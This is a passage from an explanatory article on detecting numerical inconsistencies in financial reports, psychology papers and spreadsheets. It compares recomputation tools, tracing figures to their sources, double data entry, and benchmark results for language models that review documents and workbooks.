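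A larger language model then reads the two tables in each remaining pair and decides whether the two positions refer to the same fact. CoFiTCheck first replaces all the numbers in the tables with placeholders. Otherwise the model could match figures because they are equal and miss the pairs that differ because one is wrong. If the model accepts a pair, a simple rule compares the two values and reports any difference.

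With its largest classifier, CoFiTCheck had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 87.0% on auditor's reports, 90.3% on prospectuses for initial public offerings, and 90.8% on annual reports. The system took 40.8 seconds per document on four graphics cards. Pang and colleagues estimate that it would have taken almost 13 days without the filter.

These scores measure how well the system matches figures, not how many errors it finds. On auditor's reports, precision and recall were both about 87%, and the average report had 1,130 true pairs. At those rates, CoFiTCheck would miss about 150 pairs in a typical report, along with any inconsistencies in them. It would also wrongly match about 150 other pairs. Many of those would have different values because they describe different things, so an auditor could face over a hundred false alarms in a report with only one or two real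 inconsistencies.

The filter may also have a weakness because it has access to the actual numbers. Nearly all true pairs in published documents presumably have equal values, so a filter trained on them might learn to treat a difference in value as evidence that two figures aren't a pair. Testing this would require documents with planted inconsistencies.

Still, 150 false alarms are far easier to work through than millions of pairs. An earlier system, AutoCheck, was less accurate, with F1 scores of 75.4% on auditor's reports and 81.3% on prospectuses, but Pang and colleagues report that it cut auditing hours by 52% to 68% in real use. We can't tell from that time saving whether the auditors found more errors. KPI-Check, described in *Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports* (2022), does similar work on German financial documents. It finds indicators that mean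 the same thing and compares their values after adjusting for scale, so that stating the same amount in thousands in one place and millions in another doesn't cause a false alarm.

All of these systems work by comparing repeated figures. Pang and colleagues found that over 20% of the numerical facts in such documents appear more than once, so most facts have nothing to be compared with. The systems will also miss a wrong figure that someone has copied into every table.

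### Errors that survived peer review

Some of the best evidence for recomputation comes from psychology, where researchers have rechecked large numbers of published statistics. A psychology article typically reports a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size and the type of test) and a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. The test statistic and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so anyone can recompute it without the original data.

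A free program called statcheck converts an article to plain text, searches for results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association (APA), recalculates each p-value, and compares it with the reported one. It allows for rounding. For a result of t = 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and p < .05, the recalculated p-value is .055, which looks like an error. But the unrounded t could be between 1.95 and 2.05, and a t of 2.05 gives a p-value of .0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

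Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. It extracted 258,105 p-values from 16,695 of them. Of these p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent with the other reported numbers, and 1.4% had a "gross" inconsistency, meaning one that changed whether the result was significant. Of the 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had at least one gross inconsistency.

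In LSE's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018), one of the program's developers points out that peer review did not filter these errors out, even though nobody needs the raw data to see them. This doesn't give a detection rate for peer reviewers, because nobody knows how many inconsistencies they caught before publication. Many reviewers probably never tried to recompute a p-value, so the result shows how many errors get through when checking relies mostly on reading.

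Gross inconsistencies were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). One explanation Nuijten and colleagues suggest is that researchers don't double-check results they expected. Deliberate rounding down, or journals' preference for significant results, could also produce this difference.

### How reliable is statcheck?

Thomas Schmidt, a psychologist whose own work statcheck had flagged, argued that its figures were misleading. Researchers often adjust p-values upwards, for example because they have run several tests, but report the original test statistic and degrees of freedom. Statcheck then flags a mismatch even though the researchers have done nothing wrong, and it would pass a paper that left out a necessary adjustment. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*,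 reports that statcheck flagged 18 results in one of his laboratory's papers, of which 4 were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms. In another, it found 1 real mistake and raised 16 false alarms.

Two papers from one laboratory are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Nuijten and colleagues had used a larger one, comparing statcheck with an earlier manual check of 49 articles. Statcheck read 67.5% of the results extracted by hand, and missed many that were in tables or had an extra number in the middle. It marked 7.2% of the results it read as inconsistent, while the manual check had found 4.3%. Most of the difference arose because statcheck counts p = .000 as an error and because some p-values had been adjusted.

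Estimates of statcheck's detection rate vary widely. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* cites validation studies in which it detected over 83% of inconsistencies and correctly passed over 96% of consistent results. Schmidt later reanalysed data from the program's developers and found a detection rate of only 52%. In 1,120 tests, he counted 29 correct flags, 19 false alarms and an estimated 27 missed inconsistencies. Statcheck hadn't recognised 435 of the tests, and much of the disagreement probably comes from whether those count against it.

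By Schmidt's count, the false-positive rate was about 2%, but 40% of the flags were wrong because only 5% of the tests had inconsistent results. A person still has to check each flag, but that is much less work than recalculating every result.

A more basic problem is that statcheck can only recompute results it can read. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested it on 187 short pieces of text. A semicolon instead of a comma, or square brackets instead of round ones, was enough to make it skip a result. It also skipped a correlation of 1.2 with a p-value of 3.45, both of which are impossible. In another test, it misidentified 43 made-up statistics as chi-square tests. Böschen invented these examples, so they don't show how often such problems occur in real articles, but they do show that an article may have no flags only because statcheck couldn't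 read its results.

Despite these faults, the program seems to help when journals use it before publication. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) covers more than 7,000 articles in two journals that adopted statcheck and two similar journals that didn't. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the journals that used it. The journals chose whether to adopt the program, so other changes may explain part of the difference. Some authors may also have switched to formats that statcheck can't read.

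### Averages that are impossible

The GRIM test (short for granularity-related inconsistency of means) needs even less information. It applies to averages of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The sum of N such answers is a whole number, so their average must be a whole number divided by N. *Tools of the data detective* gives the example of 25 people with a reported average of 6.98. A total of 174 would give an average of 6.96 and a total of 175 would give 7.00, so no set of answers could produce 6.98.

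A reader would have no reason to doubt 6.98 on sight, but a single division exposes the error. The test works best on small groups. With 25 people and two decimal places, only 25 of the 100 possible endings can occur, so a randomly mistyped ending would fail the test about 75% of the time. The failure rate drops to about 20% with 80 people, and with 100 or more the test can't detect anything.

*The GRIM Test* reports on 260 recent psychology articles, of which 71 had data suitable for the test. Of these, 36 had at least one average that appeared impossible, and 16 had more than one. A correct average could also fail the test if, for instance, a few people skipped a question and the reported group size was therefore too large for that question.

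An impossible average may also make little difference to a conclusion. In *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a meta-analysis of animal studies, 7 of the 11 studies suitable for GRIM showed possible inconsistencies. Leaving out all seven did not materially change the combined estimates.

Both statcheck and GRIM are much better at catching errors in reporting than errors in the data. If someone enters a survey answer as 7 instead of 1, the statistics software will calculate the average and p-value from the wrong answer. The average will still be possible and the p-value will still match its test statistic, just as the regional total matches the swapped digits.

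## The case for tracing figures to their source

Figures that add up can still be wrong, so a reviewer also has to compare each input with the record it came from. If a 1 on a completed questionnaire was entered as a 7 in the survey data, anyone who compares the two can see the error. This is the main argument for provenance tracing, which auditors have long relied on.

Tracing an input to its source adds an equation to those from cross-footing, xᵢ = sᵢ, where sᵢ is the figure in the source. The table of half-year sales has 12 figures. Its totals give six independent equations, and tracing the six regional figures gives six more, making the 12 needed to determine every figure. No error can remain in the table if the sources are right and the reviewer compares the figures with them correctly.

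### How a reviewer traces a figure

The reviewer checks each input against an invoice, ledger or contract and ticks it if the two agree. This is much quicker if the person who built the spreadsheet noted where each input came from. For North's sales of 412, the builder might write "billing system, sales by region, run on 8 January 2026, thousands of dollars, year to 31 December 2025". The period lets a reviewer spot a stale figure from the year before. The unit helps prevent anyone adding thousands to millions, and the run date matters because the billing department may correct its records later.

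A builder can also link a cell to the source file instead of typing the number. This prevents swapped digits, but the link can point to the wrong cell, so the reviewer still has to check it. The linked value may also change if someone edits the source.

Auditors trace figures in both directions. Going from the report back to the records, which they often call vouching, catches figures that are wrong or unsupported. It can't catch a missing East region, but a reviewer who starts with the invoices and looks for each one in the report will notice that East's sales aren't there.

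*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) shows how omissions can go unnoticed when nobody reads the records in full. Four AI systems searched US companies' annual reports for debt-covenant thresholds, the financial limits a company agrees to when it borrows. Other language models then read a sample of the reports in full. By the study's main definition, all four systems missed the threshold in about one in eight of the reports that stated one. All 16 misses in the sample came from rules the systems shared, such as which parts of the text to search.

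Tracing every input takes time, so auditors often trace a sample. If 5 of a financial model's 500 inputs are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 47% chance of including at least one error. Tracing the largest figures first covers more of the money but tends to miss understated figures.

### Looking again and entering again

Ticking figures against a record is a form of visual checking, which has done badly in experiments. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter data once, to enter it and then check it by eye, or to enter it twice and compare the two versions. Each student entered 30 data sheets containing six types of data.

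The students who checked by eye ended up with 2,958% more errors than the double-entry group, or about 31 times as many. They weren't significantly more accurate than the students who entered the data once. Because of these errors, two-thirds of them got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of questions measures the same thing. Some values were off by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

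The difference probably comes from what happens when someone's attention lapses. A person checking by eye has already seen 421 on the screen and only has to decide whether the 412 on paper matches. If they aren't concentrating, they tick it and the error stays. A person re-entering the data has to read the figure and type it without relying on the first entry. If they slip, the two versions usually differ, and the computer flags the mismatch.

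The same person can make both entries. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which covers trials of a drug for intestinal worms, cites evidence that double entry works better than the alternatives whether one person enters the data twice or two people enter it once each.

Double entry can still go wrong when someone resolves the mismatches. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019), researchers planted errors while entering 20 data sheets and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct them using double entry, visual checking, reading aloud with a partner or reading aloud alone. Double entry was substantially more accurate than the other three methods, although reading aloud alone was faster. But whenever students using double entry made errors, they had made the two versions match, sometimes by adding a new error. The researchers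 suggest having a new person resolve the mismatches and telling them to go back to the original sheet.

In practice, the gain from double entry seems much smaller. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, reviewed 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008. The pooled error rate was 0.29% of fields for single entry and 0.14% for double entry. Few of these papers were controlled studies, and the teams that used double entry may also have differed in other ways.

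Even so, 0.14% is far higher than independent errors would produce. With a 0.29% error rate each time, both entries would be wrong in only about 8 of every million fields (0.0029²), but the observed rate is 1,400 per million. Some of the extra errors may come from handwriting that people misread the same way twice, and others from bad corrections like the students'.

Typing errors are also only a small part of the problem. Garza and colleagues found a pooled error rate of 6.57% for medical record abstraction, which means finding information in patients' records and copying it out for a study. That is about 23 times the rate for single entry. In *The Stroke Outcomes Study 2 (SOS2)*, researchers re-entered a 10% sample of their data and found an error rate of 9.6%. Four-fifths of the errors involved one psychiatric interview, whose scores staff had to copy from a 32-page schedule onto a score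 sheet. The researchers then checked all the remaining schedules against their score sheets.

A reviewer of a financial model should trace inputs to the original invoice or ledger, because an intermediate summary may already contain the error. For the most important inputs, the reviewer should also write down the figure from the source before looking at the one in the model.

### How AI models misread a source

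Tracing thousands of figures is tedious, so reviewers may want to give the job to a language model. In *Can AI be trusted with financial data?*, Farr, Johnson, Markelevich and Montecinos tested how well a model reads company accounts. They randomly sampled 5,000 annual reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2014 and 2023, and asked the model for 26 figures, such as total assets. They supplied the reports in plain text, HTML (the format of web pages) and XBRL (a labelled format).

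The overall error rates below come from Lugo (2026), in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*. The other rates come from a summary of an earlier version of the study by Markelevich (2025).

| Error rate | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All figures | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Figures from the main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Figures from the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
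| Scale errors only | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |

A scale error is reading a figure in thousands as if it were in dollars or millions. In text and HTML, the model has to match each number to the line elsewhere in the table that gives its unit. XBRL almost eliminates these errors because it requires companies to report amounts in plain dollars.

If a model makes every figure in a set of accounts wrong by the same factor of 1,000, the columns still add up and ratios such as profit margin don't change. When the correct figures x satisfy the cross-footing equations Ax = 0, the wrong ones do too, because A(1,000x) = 1,000Ax = 0. Someone who doesn't know the company's size might not notice even an error this large.

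XBRL seems to help much less with errors other than scale errors. Subtracting scale errors from the overall error rates leaves about 10% for text, 10% for HTML and 9% for XBRL. The comparison is rough because the rates come from two versions of the study. The large improvement for figures in the notes suggests the labels also help a model find figures that are hard to locate.

Lugo reports that the model made up figures less than 2% of the time when it had the filing to work from. Most of its errors were real figures that it had misread or taken from the wrong line. A reviewer who searches the filing for such a number may well find it and mark it as correct. Models have improved since, but when the researchers repeated the test with a newer version of Google's Gemini, it made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML.

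### Catching models that cite the wrong cell

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, studied data referencing errors, their term for cases where a model misquotes a value from a table, takes it from the wrong row or column, or leaves out a row it should have included. They gave a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the correct answers and had it look for these errors in the responses of nine smaller models. Three human annotators checked 100 of its judgements and found about 93% of them correct.

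Depending on the model, between 6% and 46% of responses to questions about general tables contained at least one such error. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 14% on these questions and 34% on questions about financial reports. All nine models are small by late-2026 standards, so leading models probably have lower rates.

More than half of Qwen3-8B's financial responses with a referencing error still reached the right final answer. A test that scores only final answers would miss these errors, but they would matter to someone who reused the misquoted figure.

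Telling Qwen3-8B not to omit or misquote anything reduced its error rate on general tables only from 14.0% to 12.5%. Asking a model to look again may not help much either. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to count the first places in a table of 20 results. It listed only 19 rows and counted 16 first places instead of 17. It went through the table several more times, but left out the same row each time and kept its answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that models rely more on what they have already written than on the original table, much like a person who checks by eye after seeing the first entry.

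They therefore trained a separate small model as a critic. It compares each part of a response with the table and rejects any part where it finds a referencing error. The first model then tries again, up to eight times. In a test where half the samples contained errors, training raised the critic's F1 score from 69.5% to 78.2%. The untrained critic did only slightly better than flagging every sample, which would have scored 66.7%.

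The trained critic reduced Qwen3-8B's referencing errors on general tables from 14.0% to 10.1% of responses and raised accuracy from 77.1% to 78.3%. On financial questions, errors fell only from 33.6% to 31.2%, and accuracy rose by just 0.3 percentage points. A weaker model gained more, improving by 6.9 points on one set of questions. The study's largest gain, 12 points, came from using Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the critic and giving it the correct answers, which a reviewer of real accounts wouldn't have.

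### What tracing can miss

The source itself may be wrong. If a billing clerk mistakenly entered North's sales as 421, the sheet will match the record. To find the error, a reviewer needs a separate record, such as the customers' payments. Structured data can also differ from the document it describes. According to *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (2026), XBRL values sometimes don't match the company's filing, partly because companies add their own tags to the standard set.

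Many inputs to a financial model have no factual record behind them. A reviewer can trace a 4% growth forecast to the memo that proposed it, but this shows only that someone copied the number correctly.

A citation can also point to the right document and the wrong figure. *Open FinLLM Leaderboard* (2025) describes one attempt by GPT-4o to calculate Coca-Cola's 2023 return on assets from an XBRL file. The model read the file but failed to identify which net income figure was for 2023. XBRL International describes a model that gave five different results for the same question about companies whose revenue had increased. Several tags could count as revenue, and the question didn't specify which. Each result could come from genuine data, so a reviewer has to check the definition and the period as well as the number.

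Finally, tracing inputs doesn't test the formulas that use them. All three regional figures behind the short sum of 717 match the sales records, and so do the sales behind West's wrong commission. *FinAuditing* (2025), a test of how well language models audit XBRL filings, therefore separates errors in finding a company's reported value from errors in calculating what that value should have been.

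## The case for review by language models

Cross-footing works only on figures that someone has already decided should agree, and tracing needs a record to check them against. A language model can start with less. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* gives the example of a passenger-growth claim that contradicts a table elsewhere in the same report. A model that reads the whole report can compare the two, as a careful person would, without anyone writing an equation to link them.

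Careful human review is slow, though. According to Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), experts need about four hours to review just the tables in a company's annual report. A large team can spend weeks checking a 10-K, the annual report that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A model can read the same document in a small fraction of that time, and read it again after every draft. There is also good evidence that models are improving quickly and already find errors that a document's own authors missed, which strengthens the case for using them.

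### Inconsistencies that experts planted

Lovering and colleagues' study uses FIND, a test set from Kensho, the AI company of S&P Global, which sells credit ratings and financial data. FIND has 500 documents, 125 for developing methods and 375 for testing. They are reports from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, S&P's own presale reports (credit analyses published before a debt issue goes on sale), the 10-Q reports that US companies file each quarter, municipal bond disclosures, and non-fiction books. Half of the documents are about 60 pages or longer, and a quarter are about 130 pages or longer.

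The financial experts who planted the inconsistencies varied how far apart the conflicting passages were, whether the conflict involved numbers, and whether it was in tables, text or both. Some conflicts were structural, such as a reference to the wrong page or figure, so a FIND score covers more than numerical errors.

The researchers asked each model to list every inconsistency it could find in a document, then checked whether the list included the planted one. The score is a detection rate, so false alarms don't lower it.

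| Documents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor statistics | 75% | 80% | 88% | 87% | 85% | 92% |
| Presale reports | 48% | 53% | 71% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| 10-Q reports | 36% | 47% | 61% | 73% | 69% | 84% |
| Bond disclosures | 25% | 37% | 40% | 43% | 49% | 60% |
| Books | 31% | 39% | 45% | 52% | 61% | 63% |
| Average | 43% | 51% | 61% | 64% | 67% | 76% |

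Kensho added the results for GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 after the original study. GPT-5.5 missed 24% of the planted inconsistencies, compared with 36% for GPT-5, and on presale reports it missed half as many. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, scored slightly higher than GPT-5. With 375 documents, chance could shift a score by four or five points either way, so that small lead may not be real, but the 12-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 is too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 is no longer among the leading models of late 2026, which may well score higher.

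Models did much better on short documents, such as the labor reports, than on long ones, such as the bond disclosures. The labor reports are also more regular, so length probably isn't the whole reason. Kensho reports more failures when the conflicting passages come late in a document and when the inconsistency is structural. In the original study, Lovering and colleagues found 78 documents on which every model failed, so switching to another model they tested wouldn't have helped with those.

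These scores aren't comparable with the 63% that Panko's students managed alone. The students checked one small spreadsheet, while the models had to find one inconsistency in a document of perhaps 60 pages.

### Errors that authors had missed

Many of the inconsistencies the models listed were real and had been in the documents before the experts edited them. The researchers discovered this when they looked more closely at findings that had at first seemed wrong.

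Financial experts then judged flags from GPT-5 that didn't match a planted inconsistency and accepted more than half as genuine, an average of about one undiscovered inconsistency per financial document. At that precision, a reviewer would check roughly two flags to find one real problem, which is little work for a document that takes hours to read. A CoFiTCheck user, by comparison, could face over a hundred false alarms in a single auditor's report.

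GPT-5 did better on research papers. It found about three previously undiscovered inconsistencies per paper, and the researchers judged about 70% of its flags to be legitimate. An outside panel might have been stricter.

GPT-5's measured precision also depends on what counts as an inconsistency. Kensho uses the category "near-inconsistencies" for information that is confusing or that might conflict depending on facts outside the document. For example, a report might give revenue of 1,000 in one table and 1,009 in another, without explaining whether the second includes a business the company bought during the year. An expert could reasonably call that either an error or merely unclear. If near-inconsistencies count as useful flags, precision rises to about two-thirds for financial documents and over 90% for research papers.

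The researchers also ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on drafts of their own paper. The models found several minor inconsistencies, including one from an out-of-date table in the appendix. This is the same kind of mistake as the stale figure in the regional sales sheet, but Gemini could catch it because the old table conflicted with another part of the draft.

None of these errors affected the paper's conclusions. Finding an inconsistency also doesn't show which number is right. If one page lists North at 412 and another lists it at 421, a model can report the conflict, but someone still has to check the sales record to correct the error.

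### Finance students and GPT-4o

FIND's scores measure what models find, but not whether a person would do better. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* includes a small comparison with people. Its test set, FinED-Bench, has 973 Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors, about four per document. The documents date from after February 2025, so the models could not have seen them in training.

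The errors fall into three groups. General knowledge errors include impossible dates and missing numbers. Financial knowledge errors include misused terms and wrong units. Reasoning errors include totals that don't add up and figures that conflict with each other. The human reviewers, two second-year finance students, went through 100 of the documents.

| Type of error | Students: precision | Students: detection rate | GPT-4o: precision | GPT-4o: detection rate |
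|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 83% | 61% | 39% | 79% |
| Financial knowledge | 85% | 45% | 43% | 52% |
| Reasoning | 85% | 44% | 28% | 57% |

GPT-4o found more errors of every type than the students did, but it also raised far more false alarms. In documents with 100 reasoning errors, the students would find 44 and wrongly flag about 8 other items, while GPT-4o would find 57 and wrongly flag about 144. A reviewer who used the model instead of the students would catch 13 more errors but have to dismiss about 136 more false alarms.

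Some of those false alarms would still be useful, because a flag counted as correct only if the model also put the error in the right one of 15 categories. One document gave waste incineration capacity in "square meters per day", which is a unit error. GPT-4o flagged it as a format error and got no credit, although anyone who followed up the flag would have seen the problem. Other flags marked text that had no error, including an ordinary mention of the year 2025.

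GPT-4o also had an advantage, because the researchers used it to write the planted errors and to screen them before five human experts made the final selection. A model may find it easier to spot its own edits than people's mistakes. Two undergraduates are too few to represent professional reviewers, who might find more errors or miss different ones.

GPT-4o's results for individual categories tell us more about plausible numerical errors than its averages do. It found 91% of impossible dates and times. It found 60% of numerical inconsistencies, such as a tax rate of 6% in one place and 8% in another, but only about one in ten of its flags in this category was correct. It found only 22% of calculation errors, with a precision of 6%. In one calculation error, an annual demand of 285,995 hip joints was split into 102,264, 173,303 and 1,042. A calculator shows that these add up to only 276,609.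 The last figure should be 10,428 but has lost its final digit.

GPT-4o is an old model by now, and it answered without first reasoning at length. The same tests suggest that reasoning helps a great deal. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, had an overall F1 score of 27% without a reasoning step and 43% with one. Further training on similar planted errors raised its score with reasoning to 54%, higher than GPT-4o's 48%, though some of that gain may come from learning how this particular set of errors was made.

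Even with reasoning on, Qwen3-14B found only 13% of calculation errors, though its precision on them was 43%, far better than GPT-4o's.

The researchers also tested GPT-5 on a small English set of 56 documents with 198 errors, which they didn't give to the students. The model had a precision of 57% and found half the errors. That precision is higher than GPT-4o's in any of the three groups, but the documents are different, so the improvement is hard to measure.

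Models again did worse on longer documents. The best F1 score was about 60% on industry research reports, which are short, but less than 10% on bond prospectuses. The effect of position within a document differed between the two test sets. In FIND, models did worse when the evidence came late, while in FinED-Bench, most models did worst in the middle and best at the end.

FinED-Bench leaves out balance sheets and income statements on the grounds that errors in them often come from the underlying data, so checking them can require a thorough review of past records. A reader of the finished document can't see errors of that kind.

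### Checking a statement against its transactions

A model can look for such errors if it also has the records. Wang, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 financial statements from large US companies, along with lists of transactions that should explain the figures (*Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, 2025). The work also appears under the title *AuditBench*.

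The researchers started with 371 statements and had GPT-4 insert errors of four kinds: a missing row, a wrong number, an extra row, or a row in the wrong category. They tested the models on random samples of 150 statements with one error and 150 with several, as well as on correct statements.

Both models gave the right verdict on every statement, correct or not. The task was probably easy, since GPT-3.5 found only 5% of the errors in FinED-Bench. Real transaction records are mostly confidential, so GPT-4 wrote the ones used here too. The researchers gave it an example to follow in which the transactions are already sorted under the line they add up to, with the sum written out. Meta's cash of $41,862 million, for instance, appears as 22,000 from advertising plus 22,862 from selling investments, less 3,000 in wages. A company's real ledger has far more entries, and an auditor has to work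 out which of them belong to each line.

GPT-4 was worse at locating the wrong row than at judging whether a statement contained an error. It located the row in 74% of statements with one error and 59% of those with several. Location matters because an auditor who knows only that a balance sheet is wrong still has most of the work to do.

GPT-4 completed the whole audit in only 4% of cases with one error and 3% of cases with several. But to do that, it had to find the error, explain it, cite the relevant accounting standard and correct the table almost perfectly. Its first choice of standard was right only about a quarter of the time when there was one error, so many of the audits failed for reasons other than a missed wrong figure.

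The paper itself is inconsistent about how accurately GPT-4 names the type of error, though either version looks plausible by itself. The accuracy is about 50% in the text, but in the tables it is 90% for statements with one error and 75% for those with several.

In a much larger test, *SEC-FinTables*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2026) assembled 103,395 real and altered tables to see whether models notice logical inconsistencies, such as totals that don't match their components. They conclude that current models have "only partial competence" at this. A program could catch such inconsistencies by adding up the columns, once it knows which figures belong to which total.

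### Finding errors in spreadsheets

A model can check more in a spreadsheet than in a printed table because the formulas are visible. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, tested 20 models on a simple profit-and-loss sheet for a computer chip factory with 12 planted errors. The errors, some of which Thorne calls "obvious", included inconsistent fixed costs, a wrong calculation of the cost of goods sold, and a profit figure that ignored fixed costs. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12.

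Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect score on 12 errors, the best result among 20 models, doesn't show that it would find every error on another sheet, even one just as simple. A model with an 80% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, would find all 12 about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). If 20 such models took the test, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one got a perfect score.

Thorne also gave the models a version of Panko's wall problem. It requires building a calculation, so it gives some idea of whether the models could recompute one. Sixteen of the 20 got both bids right, whereas 38% of the students' spreadsheets in Panko's experiment were wrong. But the problem has been in the research literature since the 1990s, so the models may have seen it before. Two of the models that failed, Mistral and an older GPT-4, gave identical wrong answers, with each bid £748.80 too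 high, so checking one against the other would not have revealed the error.

A model's results on one spreadsheet task did not reliably predict its results on another. In ICAEW's *The best and worst GenAIs for spreadsheets*, Thorne describes the models' performance as "very fractured across different tasks", with some doing well on one and failing completely on another.

Some tests of spreadsheet repair don't involve plausible errors. *Benchmark Dataset Generation and Evaluation for Excel Formula Repair with LLMs* (2025) covers formulas that produce runtime errors. Excel already flags these errors, so a model only has to work out the fix.

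*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) is much closer to real work. Its 100 debugging tasks use workbooks that financial experts built from company reports and filings, then deliberately put errors into. The average workbook has 21 sheets and the largest has 99. The ten types of error include double counting and references to the wrong cells. The instructions don't specify what kind of error to look for or where, and the model can run its own programs on the file as well as read it.

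| Model | Cells needing a change that ended up right | Workbooks completely fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29% | 10% |

Both columns measure how well models repair workbooks, not how many errors they find. An average debugging task requires changes to 657 cells, but a single wrong formula can make hundreds of dependent cells wrong. A model that fixes that formula may get credit for all of them, so getting half the cells right doesn't mean finding half the errors. The second column can understate how many errors a model finds, because a workbook counts as fixed only if every cell matches the experts' version. A model fails if it finds every error but repairs one wrongly, or if it changes a cell that was already correct.

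Still, models seem to have particular trouble finding what is wrong. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete financial models from instructions, it got 90% of the required cells right and finished 34% of the tasks perfectly. Those tasks needed more changes than the debugging ones, but the instructions specified what to build. This is consistent with the researchers' finding that failures across the whole benchmark were mainly caused by models not inspecting the spreadsheet enough and choosing the wrong cells to change.

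Panko's students also found fewer errors when they could stop whenever they liked. Models too may find more errors if they have to look for longer, but the benchmark doesn't test this because it gave every model the same limit of 50 steps.

The researchers also tried four commercial products, including Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel, on a sample of 30 tasks from the benchmark. The sample included building and charting as well as debugging. None of the products outperformed the models in the researchers' own setup.

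People can solve the tasks. Two experts who hadn't helped build a task each tried to solve it, and the researchers revised the task until the solutions agreed. This doesn't give a human success rate, because disagreements led to revisions instead of counting as failures.

### One prompt and one set of documents

The main objection to relying on these scores is that each comes from one prompt on one set of documents, so it gives a company little evidence of whether a model has found all the errors in the company's own document.

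The prompt alone can change the results substantially. FinED-Bench tested different instructions on five small models, or versions of models. When given the whole document, some worked examples and a request for all types of error at once, the models found 28% of the errors on average, with a precision of 37%. When asked about one type of error at a time, they found 37%, but precision fell to 16%. Neither result is the models' true detection rate. A company that can afford to follow up false alarms would prefer the second prompt and find more errors than the headline score suggests.

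Most published scores come from a fairly simple setup, so they may understate what models can do. A reviewer could run a model several times, ask it about one table at a time, or have it write code to do the sums. Splitting up a long document doesn't always help, though. The best average F1 score in the same experiment was 31% with whole documents and 29% when the researchers cut them into chunks. A model given only one chunk can't compare it with a table elsewhere in the document.

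A detection rate for single errors also overstates the chance of finding every error in a document that has several. FIND plants one inconsistency in each document. If a document has three, and GPT-5.5 has an independent 76% chance of catching each, it will catch all three 44% of the time. With five, the chance is 25%. For bond disclosures, where GPT-5.5's detection rate is 60%, the chance of catching all three is 22%.

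A lack of flags from a model is also hard to interpret. When a program cross-foots a table, the reviewer knows exactly which sums it checked, but a model's list of flags doesn't show which passages it compared. A missing flag could mean that two figures agree or that the model never compared them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a bond disclosure contains one inconsistency like those in FIND, of which GPT-5.5 misses 40% in such documents. If the model reads the disclosure and flags nothing, that chance falls to about 29% (0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5)). For a labor statistics report, where the model catches 92%, it falls to about 7%. A company with its own kind of document would have to plant some errors in it to find out which result is closer.

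## Whether people and models miss the same errors

A company that adds a language model to its human reviewers gains most if the two miss different errors. Ribes, Szende and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far of a recent model on a large working spreadsheet, in *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health-Economic Model?* They had no human comparison group, but their results by type of error can be compared with those from earlier experiments on people.

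The researchers started with a real workbook for judging whether a cancer treatment is worth its cost. It has 24 sheets and about 91,000 formula cells, and projects how many patients will be stable, getting worse or dead at each point in time. They made 72 copies with one planted error each, and another copy with all 72 errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each copy three times, with plain prompts and no extra tools.

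| Planted errors that Claude found | One error per workbook | All 72 in one workbook |
|---|---|---|
| In at least two of three rounds | 58 (81%) | 33 (46%) |
| In at least one round | 64 (89%) | 51 (71%) |

When each workbook contained one error, Claude found between 56 and 60 of the 72 errors in each of three rounds. Its verdict was the same in all three rounds for 59 of them. It missed eight of those every time, so it found the other 51 every time.

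Claude flagged a median of eight cells per review. Some of the extra flags may have marked cells that the planted error made wrong, or real errors already in the workbook, so the median can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate. In the copy with all 72 errors, Claude raised seven false alarms.

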